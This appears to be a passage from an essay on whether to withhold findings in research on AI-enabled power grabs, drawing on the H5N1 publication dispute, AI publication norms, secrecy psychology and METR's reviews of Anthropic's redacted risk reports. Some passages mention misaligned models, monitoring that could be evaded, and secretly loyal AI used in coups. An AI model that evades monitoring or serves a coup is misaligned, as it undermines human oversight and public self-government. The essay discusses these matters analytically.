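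A similar widening happened recently in US biology, though it affected funding rather than publication. In May 2025 the White House ordered a crackdown on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, such as work that makes an infectious agent spread more easily or cause worse disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, described what happened next in a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Staff at one of its institutes listed projects that could fit the definition, then cut the list to those they thought did. NIH's principal deputy director overruled them and had them submit the full list for a pause. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, reported more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. NIH's *USG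 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* later kept everything on the list of potentially dangerous work on hold until the agency had set detailed requirements.

So "might be dangerous" came to have the same consequences as "is dangerous". This shows how little an official gains by keeping a list short. Informal norms among researchers wouldn't necessarily change the same way, because this change happened quickly and under political orders.

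### Gatekeepers nobody chose

A further objection to research on power grabs is that a small, unelected group decides what the public learns about the danger, even though the field exists because a few people might gain power that nobody else can check.

The power to withhold a finding is limited. A researcher who deletes a paragraph has no coercive power, and journal editors also decide what to publish without being elected. An author can take a rejected paper to another journal, and other people can study the same question.

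The objection is stronger when researchers share their findings privately with governments or AI companies. A private warning can get a weakness fixed without publicizing it. But it also goes to the kind of institution whose leaders might attempt a power grab, while the soldiers, civil servants and voters who might have to resist them are not told. If the warning leads to a new safeguard, citizens will live under it without knowing why it exists, which is a problem of legitimacy even if the safeguard is good.

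One response is to give the decision to a formal body with known members and written criteria. The United States had such a body for biology, and in 2011 it had to decide whether two papers on bird flu were too dangerous to publish.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Two research groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. NIH had funded both projects. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted one to *Nature*.

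The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the papers were safe to publish. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes the review in detail. On 12 October 2011, eight members began receiving the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined them. Over five and a half weeks, the board exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. It then recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive.

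The board was unanimous, and it had never asked for a restriction before. It had been meeting since 2005 and had cleared two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus in its first year. So the range of findings considered hazardous doesn't always widen, at least when a formal body reviews only a few papers.

The advice wasn't binding. The government passed it to the authors and journals, and in December promised to set up a secure way of sharing the missing details. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that the editors of both journals wouldn't decide until they knew how genuine researchers would get those details. In January the authors and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind.

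In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of the two papers under tight security. According to the meeting's report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the participants preferred full disclosure on public-health grounds, after work to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety. They also agreed that redaction wasn't viable for these papers. Some pointed out that the methods weren't new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Nobody had a practical way to send the details to health laboratories worldwide while keeping them confidential. As Scientific American notes, most participants were academic flu researchers, who may have been more sympathetic to publication than a broader group.

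The sharing system was never set up, partly because export-control law limits the international transfer of technology that could be used for weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the exemption holds only while researchers share their results openly. When the two groups reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption and could no longer talk freely about the work with colleagues abroad. This made it harder to share the papers even with the people who were supposed to receive them.

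The board met again on 29 and 30 March. The foreign experts there could read the revised papers only because the US and Dutch governments had issued special export licences, and they had to return their copies. The authors had clarified that the altered viruses didn't necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood. The board also heard new data from the field and a classified security briefing.

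The board's options had also changed. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR, in a report carried by GBH, that officials had said the details couldn't be shared with only some people. That left full publication or none. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) is less definite, stating that officials had not yet identified a mechanism for limited sharing but were still exploring the possibility. Under either account, the board had no such mechanism available when it voted.

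The NSABB voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also feared that withholding the papers would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse immediately, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit much from it.

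In a leaked letter, Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) from CIDRAP News, which his own research centre publishes. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same type of research themselves, so the decision would affect them. Nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance spoke. Osterholm called the security briefing useless and told the board that Fouchier had already found another mutation that would raise the same problem. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* adds that Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested experts whom the organisers didn't invite.

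Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, denied that her office had steered the board. According to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012), she replied that her office had received no suggestions from Osterholm for additional speakers, and that many board members had found the briefing "thorough and helpful".

The meeting was closed, so outsiders can't easily tell who was right, but the arrangement gave them reason for suspicion either way. NIH had paid for the research, it managed the board, and its staff planned the meeting. Some members also depended on NIH grants. Imperiale admitted that the risk of upsetting a funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience in favouring publication. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funds infectious-disease research, called the idea of revenge against board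 members "preposterous".

The US government accepted the board's advice in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May. Fouchier was still dealing with Dutch export controls in April, and his paper came out on 22 June.

The board's formal procedure worked poorly. It started after the experiments were finished, and the board's preferred solution depended on a system that nobody had built. The reversal is hard to interpret because the board received new evidence at the same time as it lost the middle option of controlled access. Several members said afterwards that they would still have preferred that option, so the 12 who voted for Fouchier's paper didn't necessarily all think full publication was best.

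Still, critics could make these complaints because the board's members were publicly known, and it had recorded its votes and published the dissenters' reasons. Even so, Osterholm's letter became public only through a leak, and NIH gave journalists Patterson's reply only after sharing it with Congress. If three colleagues talk an author out of publishing a paper on coups, they hold no recorded vote and probably write no letter that could leak.

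The board later listed four attributes that might justify restricting a bird flu finding:

- The altered virus could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills and materials.

It conceded that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments". They would be even more subjective for a political finding, because researchers can't use animal experiments to test how dangerous it is.

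The conflict of interest proved harder to fix. On the first day of the March meeting, the government released a new policy requiring agencies to review risky research that they fund. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, pointed out that the policy didn't require the reviewers to be disinterested. Thirteen years later, members of both chambers of the US Congress were proposing an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk biological research, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

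### Rules that AI researchers proposed

AI researchers have also tried to work out who should decide, but mostly for research that makes AI more capable or easier to misuse, not for research on power grabs.

Partnership on AI looked at computer security, where the finder of a flaw usually tells whoever maintains the software before telling the public. In AI, it is often unclear whom to tell. Realistic fake video, for example, exploits human eyesight, so there is no maintainer to notify. A researcher could warn people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to build them, and checking those claims takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Power-grab research has a similar problem, because a constitution has no vendor to notify, and the officials who could repair a weak institution may be the ones who would exploit it.

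Partnership on AI also suggested a pool of experts who would advise on difficult cases under non-disclosure agreements. The pool might include security specialists, social scientists, representatives of affected communities and science-fiction writers. The project later produced a white paper with six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The recommendations were not binding, so they did not change who had the power to decide.

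Partnership on AI and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute held two workshops in May 2020, and the institute then published its own advice. Its *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warns that stricter norms could create a "black market" for research. Researchers might circulate rejected papers by other routes, where the work would escape mainstream criticism and perhaps become more dangerous. The institute concluded that this risk was too small to count against stricter norms. Most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need respectable publications, so they gain little from releasing a rejected paper another way.

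That reassurance is weaker for research on power grabs. Forethought published its main report on its own website, and much of the discussion takes place on forums. If a journal rejected a paper in this field as too dangerous, its author could post it online the same afternoon.

The institute also sketched a scoring system. Reviewers would rate the likelihood of each listed risk from 0 to 5, multiply it by a weight for severity, and add up the results. A paper whose average score exceeded a set limit could face rejection, further discussion by outside experts, or stricter conditions. But the score includes only risks, so a paper that would prevent a coup would do no better than a useless one with the same risks. A journal that relied on the score would make gatekeepers' existing bias toward caution part of its rules. The institute recognized the danger of gatekeeping and proposed a public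 list of rejected papers with the reasons for each. People would then at least know that something had been withheld, though some titles and reasons would have to be vague. These were also proposals that journals and conferences would have had to adopt.

The sharpest disagreement was about whether outsiders should help write the rules. In *Needed: AI infohazard policy*, a LessWrong post from September 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wanted alignment researchers to debate the subject among themselves and agree on guidelines. One reader replied that it would be unwise for the AI safety community to decide what to withhold from everyone else without consulting the wider machine-learning community, since much of the work under discussion was theirs.

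Kosoy answered that the guidelines were for alignment researchers' own work. Most of the wider AI community didn't share those researchers' assumptions about the risk and was, in Kosoy's view, doing harm. Kosoy wanted to keep the information from these people, so saw little sense in asking them to help write the rules. Another participant suggested starting with something less contentious, such as a list of trusted people willing to give feedback in confidence.

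Kosoy's answer is reasonable if the outsiders are the hazard. But in power-grab research, only a small minority of outsiders might misuse a finding. Most of the others are people the research is supposed to protect, and leaving them out needs another justification.

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal secrecy policy, partly so that others could hold the company to account. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of advanced AI, and explicitly excludes information that is merely bad for public relations. It classes every project as secret, private or public. Named individuals may know about a secret project, and named groups may know about a private one. A coordinator has access to everything.

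The company used arithmetic to explain why it needed restrictions. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%.

Conjecture's rules make secrecy much easier than release. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator must agree unless he can justify refusing. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy. The four possible candidates it named, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, had all given feedback on the policy, so the outside check would have come from people already close to the company.

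Conjecture's list of presumed hazards shows how broad the category can become even when it is written down. The list includes revealing that the company is interested in a technique for training networks faster, even if the technique has already been published. The concern is that this would draw attention to the technique (an "attention hazard"). That may be justified, but it leaves very little that an employee could safely say about such work.

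The policy also gives mixed guidance on whether its secrets should be shallow or deep. Employees should be open about the policy's existence if asked directly, but they are advised to avoid implying that there are hazardous projects, and ideally nobody without a need to know should learn how many exist. Conjecture planned quarterly reviews and better guidelines on the default after some months of trial. Outsiders would find it hard to judge how well the policy worked, since a company with ten important secrets would look much the same as one with none.

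### Someone who publishes alone

A person who publishes a dangerous finding without consulting anybody is no more accountable than a gatekeeper. Both decide for everyone the finding might harm, though nobody chose them to.

The risk that someone wrongly publishes a dangerous finding grows with the number of people who have it. Suppose ten researchers independently discover something too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The least cautious person decides for the whole group, so a researcher who wants to publish when nine informed colleagues don't should suspect that the mistake is their own.

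Vetoes, by contrast, can block harmless findings. If ten people must all agree to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless finding dangerous, they will block it about 40% of the time. Conjecture's requirement that every project member agree has this weakness. The unilateralist's curse is also less worrying if ten researchers made the same discovery independently, because the finding probably isn't very rare. An attacker may have found it too, in which case withholding it protects less than the researchers think.

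Both the lone publisher and the gatekeeper can impose their mistakes on everyone else. Once a paper is public, anyone can read it, attack it and blame the author, but nobody can withdraw the information. A gatekeeper can release a withheld paper later, but until then hardly anyone can object. During the bird flu dispute Osterholm liked to say, "You can't unring a bell," and he had a point. When the danger is serious and unclear, a short delay usually does little harm, and the paper can still be published or withheld afterward.

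This is a much weaker argument for keeping quiet indefinitely. A withheld finding comes out only if somebody goes back to it. The biosecurity board reversed itself within about four months, but the manuscripts existed, two journals were waiting for them, and many scientists were complaining. If a researcher never writes the paper, nobody will be waiting for it. Silence about power grabs can also do permanent harm. If a paper would have persuaded legislators to close a loophole, publishing it won't help after someone has used that loophole to seize and entrench power.

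## Why withheld evidence attracts both undue trust and suspicion

People who withhold a finding often still want to use it. A researcher may tell a funder that one project is urgent, or tell a newcomer that another is hopeless, and say that the evidence is too dangerous to show. The listener can't check the evidence and has to decide how far to trust the researcher. They may also wonder whether danger is the real reason for the secrecy.

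### How much to believe

Someone who says "I have evidence that is too dangerous to show" has given the listener a little evidence, provided that people who really have such evidence say this more often than people who don't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, turns this into a calculation. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

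odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of hearing this if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the claim is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 researchers have sound evidence. If 60% of those with sound evidence claim to have it, and 20% of those without it make the same claim, then 32 researchers make the claim and 18 of them are right. Hearing the claim therefore raises a listener's confidence that a researcher has sound evidence from 30% to 56%.

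But a person with dangerous knowledge looks both clever and responsible, and some people will want to look that way. If this leads half of those without sound evidence to say they are withholding it, 35 of them will make the same claim as the 18 who are right, and a listener should be only 34% confident that any one claim is right.

| People with sound evidence who say it | People without it who say it | Belief, starting from 30% |
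|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 56% |
| 60% | 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 15% |

Claiming to have evidence that is too dangerous to share can count against the speaker. If people who have such evidence say so only 20% of the time, and people who don't have it make the claim more often than that, a listener who hears the claim should become less confident that the speaker has the evidence.

In some fields listeners can estimate these percentages from experience. A fund manager with a secret method, for example, still has to report returns. Someone with secret evidence about power grabs may never have to show anything, so a listener who trusted them too much ten years ago may still not know it.

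The same rule applies to suspicion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a report's authors are protecting an ally, then notices that the report leaves out a name or a detail. If authors who are protecting an ally would leave it out four times as often as other authors, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9. The probability is then about 31%, which still leaves an innocent explanation more than twice as likely.

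The same reader can sensibly trust withheld evidence and suspect the authors' motives, because the evidence may be sound and the authors may still be hiding it to help a friend.

### People overrate secrets they get to see

Real listeners don't work out ratios, and may instead treat secrecy as a sign of quality. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2013) tested this shortcut in *The Secrecy Heuristic* with three experiments, all about US foreign policy.

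*how secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article reposted on a political forum, describes two experiments. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played advisers to the State Department and judged whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. They read one good and one bad thing about each politician. The researchers told some participants that the bad information had been classified and the others that the good information had been. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the bad information was classified and 3.01 when the good information was.

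In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado rated two real documents about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Only one carried a stamp showing that it had once been secret. The students rated the National Security Council document about 8 out of 11 if they thought it had been secret and 6.89 if they thought it had always been public.

The effect was smaller overall than that comparison suggests. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey 2013) gives average ratings across both documents of 7.46 for secret and 6.93 for public, a gap of about half a point. If the groups were about the same size, the secret stamp barely raised the rating of the other document, which came from the State Department. Perhaps people expect the National Security Council to have better secrets, or perhaps a sample of 56 students is too small to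 show whether the stamp's effect differed between the documents.

In the third experiment, people again rated a National Security Council document more highly when they thought it was secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when these were based on secret information. This matters for gatekeepers because it suggests that secret evidence can make a decision seem better, regardless of the quality of the evidence.

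In the comments under Richey's post, Dick Heuer, apparently the former CIA officer who wrote a well-known book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, objected that preferring secret information isn't a bias unless public information is more likely to be correct. Another commenter replied that people in the experiments rated identical information differently. Both have a point. The participants couldn't have known that the label was arbitrary, and outside a laboratory a classified report may well be better than a newspaper story. But a third commenter pointed out that the label becomes a worse guide if officials stamp everything "secret" to be on the safe side. The same thing happens in the example above when more people without sound evidence start claiming to have it.

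A government secret usually comes from an agency whose staff collect and check information for a living. A secret in research on AI-enabled power grabs may be one person's idea, withheld because two friends advised against posting it. Someone who trusts such an idea as much as an intelligence report is relying on checks that nobody carried out.

Judges may defer to secrecy too. A scholar who studied legal challenges to national-security secrecy told the University of Chicago Law School that only about 5 or 6% succeed, and suggested that the secrecy heuristic is one reason. Another possible reason is that the government is usually right to withhold, though some of the failed challenges concerned information that seemed unrelated to national security.

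The US case for invading Iraq shows the harm this trust can do. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the Bush administration released selected parts of the intelligence while it argued for war. By the time the public could read a heavily redacted version of the full estimate, the war was well under way. The central claims were wrong, and citizens had trusted them after seeing only the evidence chosen by an administration that wanted to persuade them.

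### People who see only the gaps suspect a cover-up

*Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) tested the opposite reaction using the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, while a long-lived conspiracy theory blames a US Navy missile.

All participants first read a short, balanced account of both explanations. A third then read three government documents supporting the official one, another third read the same documents with black boxes added, and the rest read recipes from an old cookbook. The boxes covered only blank space, so both groups with documents could read the same words.

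In the first experiment, with 2,524 people, those who saw black boxes believed in the conspiracy more strongly than those who saw clean documents, by 0.15 standard deviations. That is a small effect. In the second experiment, with 2,515 new participants, the researchers added a note that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security. They counted people as believers if their average answer was on the conspiracy side of the scale:

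| What people read | Believers, no reason given | Believers, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 26% | 29% |
| Documents without black boxes | 18% | 20% |
| Documents with black boxes | 24% | 24% |

A note giving a plausible reason for the redactions didn't eliminate the suspicion. The gap between clean and redacted documents shrank from six percentage points to four, but the two measurements were taken more than a year apart with different participants, so the note may not have caused the change.

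The researchers expected blacked-out text to have more effect on people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, but they found no clear difference. So an author who withholds a paragraph can't assume that only those people will draw conclusions from the omission.

The figures are also mildly encouraging for anyone thinking of publishing with parts removed. Redacted documents persuaded fewer people than complete ones, but they never produced more believers than recipes did, and in the second experiment they produced fewer. However, the people who read recipes didn't know that documents were being kept from them, so they stand for the public facing a deep secret. The experiments don't show how people react when they know a report exists but can't see any of it.

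Even after reading complete documents, about one person in five still believed in a conspiracy. Other research is less favourable to openness. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea in which transparency had a subdued and sometimes negative effect on trust. People who learn how an institution works may dislike what they see. A researcher who publishes everything to seem trustworthy may therefore be disappointed, though a reader who trusts an institution less after learning the facts may simply be better informed.

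The reason for secrecy seems to affect how people react to it in some settings. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which people generally disliked governments negotiating in secret. They minded less if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely, and more if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Two common reasons for withholding research on power grabs are that it could help a plotter and that it could stir up opposition. The public may accept the first reason but resent the second.

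Partial secrecy can also reassure people. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on what happens when unnamed officials reveal selected secrets about military action. It argues that such disclosures can raise support for using force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. A hint from an insider may therefore persuade people more than a complete account would, which gives insiders a reason to hint.

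These results are compatible. People overrated secret information when Travers and colleagues let them read it, and grew suspicious when Nyhan and colleagues showed them only that something was missing. When a document circulates privately, the chosen readers may overrate it while everyone else grows suspicious of it, and each group may find the other unreasonable. This is a guess, because nobody has tested these effects on research about AI, and the experiments used Americans judging their own government.

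### Claims that nobody can bet against

People in AI safety who wrongly claim to have dangerous knowledge usually face no consequences, which makes such claims less likely to be sound. Millidge, who wrote about how secrecy goes wrong in AI alignment, compares such a claim to a stock that investors can't sell short. Short selling lets people who think a stock is overpriced profit if it falls, and their bets help bring the price down. Someone who doubts a hidden idea can't show that it fails, so people who overclaim keep the credit.

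Access to secrets also becomes a sign of rank, since senior people tend to know more of them, and colleagues often accept senior people as judges of which ideas are dangerous. A leader can then defend a decision by citing reasons that are too hazardous to share, and a junior colleague who disagrees can't dispute reasons they haven't seen. Millidge mostly has honest mistakes in mind, but adds that a cynical leader could use the same claims to stop colleagues from comparing what they know, or to threaten a whistleblower.

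People in AI safety have also argued about how much to defer to private documents they have only heard about. Deference can be reasonable, because an experienced researcher may have spent months on a question, talked to officials who won't speak publicly, and written a better argument than anything in print. A newcomer who ignores reports of such a document could waste a year on a plan that well-informed people have already rejected.

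A rumour about a withheld document leaves out most of what would help someone judge it. People who hear the rumour may not know whether the document is a careful report or four pages of notes, whether the author has since changed their mind, or whether the people recommending it have read it.

Even when a private document exists and is good, listeners can easily count it more than once. Suppose a listener is 30% confident that a plan won't work, and treats a credible mention of private evidence as tripling the odds. Three colleagues then each say they have private reasons to think the plan won't work. If the listener counts these as three separate pieces of evidence, the odds rise 27-fold and confidence reaches 92%. But if all three colleagues are repeating what they heard about the same document, there is one piece of evidence, and confidence should rise only to about 56%. In published work,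 citations would expose the overlap. In private conversation, the listener may have to ask an impolite question, such as "Have you read it, or did someone tell you about it?"

If all three have read the document and found it convincing, their agreement is stronger evidence than a single mention. It is weaker evidence than three independent studies, because the document's author chose what went into it and probably chose the readers too.

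### What AI companies don't publish

Outsiders have more reason to be suspicious when the person withholding evidence would benefit from hiding it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read 2018 report, warned that danger could become a pretext for secrecy. Most of the recent evidence about what AI companies hold back concerns AI research in general rather than research on power grabs, and much of it comes from current and former staff talking to journalists or bloggers.

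In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that summarises the report, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a rule that authors must convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. DeepMind replied that its policy changes preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider research community.

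Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish economic research on AI's harms, according to four people close to the situation. A departing economist had told colleagues that the team felt a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope.

Neither case is strictly pretextual secrecy, because nobody reported danger as the main reason for the restrictions, and an estimate of how many jobs AI will destroy is hard to weaponize. But if a company withholds research that makes it look bad, outsiders should be more cautious about believing the company when it does cite danger.

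Staff accounts disagree about how much pressure there is. The forum post quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company publishes most of its research relevant to extreme risks from AI. Gao also warned that others there might find it harder to ignore pushback. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met such pushback on several projects. A third person, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Calvin French-Owen, another former employee, wrote that many people at OpenAI work on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and that the company doesn't publish most of their work.

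Two researchers at Anthropic gave the forum post's author a more favourable picture of their employer. The first said that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The author got the impression that the company weighed the benefits of each release against the risk of misuse and the commercial cost, and leaned towards publishing. The second said that researchers were generally very free to publish, but that teams often weighed how useful a result would be against the effort of writing it up.

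That effort is probably the main reason safety research at AI companies stays unpublished, and the forum post's author agrees. Writing a good paper takes months. Engineers may make a dozen small improvements to a safety system, none of which seems worth a paper. Publishing early results may cause a false alarm if they turn out to be wrong. Some researchers also worry that AI models trained on a lot of text about AI systems misbehaving may learn to misbehave.

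The post also lists less innocent motives, which it calls "safety hoarding". A company may want to be the only one with a reputation for safe models, or to be ready before its competitors when regulation tightens. It may also want to hide from critics a safety method that it has found but considers too expensive to use. The author presents these as incentives and doesn't claim to have evidence that any company has acted on them. The closest documented parallel is in the self-driving car industry. In interviews that Sandhaus and colleagues published in April 2025, people in that industry said that companies keep crash data to themselves partly because safety knowledge gives them a competitive edge.

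When no paper appears, outsiders can't tell whether the team was busy or an executive withheld the work. They can learn more from which papers do appear. A company that withholds findings only because they are dangerous should withhold flattering ones about as often as equally dangerous embarrassing ones. If it keeps publishing the flattering ones but not the embarrassing ones, danger is unlikely to be its only reason. Only someone who has seen both the published and the withheld findings could test this properly.

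### What METR found behind the redactions

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. It shared the internal version with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models. The report is about dangerous AI in general, but the case offers a rare chance to compare public evidence with the material behind it.

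*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the risk that Anthropic's models would cause serious harm by pursuing goals the company didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

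So anyone who assumed the missing examples were much like the published ones would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was somewhat reassured by the public version, but only on the stated assumption that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

This doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith. Descriptions of weaknesses are often both embarrassing and dangerous. An example of monitoring going wrong, for instance, is embarrassing but could also help someone evade the monitoring. A company that withheld examples purely because they were dangerous would therefore still tend to publish a picture that was too reassuring. Likewise, if researchers studying power grabs leave out the most exploitable weaknesses they find in an institution, readers will think it is safer than it is, even if every decision to withhold was honest and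 correct.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report for their review, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says the company's feedback led to small changes but didn't alter any conclusions. The public still can't see the examples, so it has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

METR's next assessment, published in November, involved much more secrecy. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had extensive access and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Helping competitors move faster could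 be bad for safety and would certainly be bad for Anthropic's business, so the redactions could reflect honest caution, commercial interest or both. Even someone who knew everything about the redactions, perhaps including the people who made them, might be unable to tell how much each motive mattered.

In this case the internal report was also less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with the company's own estimate, but it left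 out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR did disclose that material had been withheld. Its agreement with Anthropic let it say whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An earlier study of four AI companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers who trust METR can therefore worry less about most of the redactions.

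A month before the October review, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges relied partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

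METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, which give readers some reason to expect gentle treatment. But in its October review, METR strongly criticised Anthropic's evidence and told the public that the hidden examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, which an organisation protecting the company would be unlikely to do. Suspicious readers can reply that METR may have left out something even harsher. No published review could rule that out, which is a good reason not to treat the suspicion as proof.

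Research on power grabs also has documented links to AI companies. Two *AI-Enabled Coups* authors did most of their research at Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Holden Karnofsky, who later reviewed the report, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy published all this at the time, eight years before the report came out, and nothing suggests that it affected the text. But a reader who notices that the report is careful about names, and then discovers these links on their own, may suspect that the links explain the caution.

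### Leaving out names

Davidson and 80,000 Hours advise writers on AI-enabled power grabs to avoid adversarial wording and singling out individuals, because they worry about polarisation. If the public sees a safeguard as an attack on one president or chief executive, that person's supporters will oppose it, and their opponents may want it only until their own side is in charge. A limit on what any leader can do with military AI has to survive a change of government, so it needs support from people who disagree about the current leader.

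Another reason for restraint is that, as 80,000 Hours points out, preventing extreme concentrations of power is in almost everyone's interests, including those of most of the powerful, who might otherwise lose out to a rival. An executive who would support a rule that binds all AI companies may fight it if its advocates present that executive as the villain. Accusing someone who hasn't done anything is also unfair, and it risks a lawsuit.

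But the research itself makes the advice uncomfortable. 80,000 Hours includes the leaders of AI companies among the people who could use secretly loyal AI systems to stage a coup, and Forethought worries about them too. 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a scenario in which executives at a company called Apex AI gradually gain control of government decisions through models that quietly favour the company. It adds a note that the companies are made up and that it has no real-world actors in mind. The note is sensible and probably true, but there are only a handful of real companies that readers could have in mind.

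Leaving out the candidates' names doesn't protect them much when everyone can guess who they are, and it makes the warning harder to test. Nobody can refute the statement that "a company leader could obtain an unguarded model". If a researcher wrote that the chief executive of a named company could obtain one without a second person's approval, the company could show that the claim was wrong or fix the problem. Softened language therefore leaves mistakes uncorrected, much as withholding a paragraph does.

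The advice also changes what readers should infer from an omission. In the earlier example, suspicion rose from 10% to 31% because authors protecting an ally were four times as likely as others to leave out the name, say 80% against 20%. If the advice catches on and that 20% rises to 60%, the same omission should raise suspicion only from 10% to 13%. This helps honest authors, but it equally helps an author who is protecting an ally and can now truthfully say that leaving out names is common.

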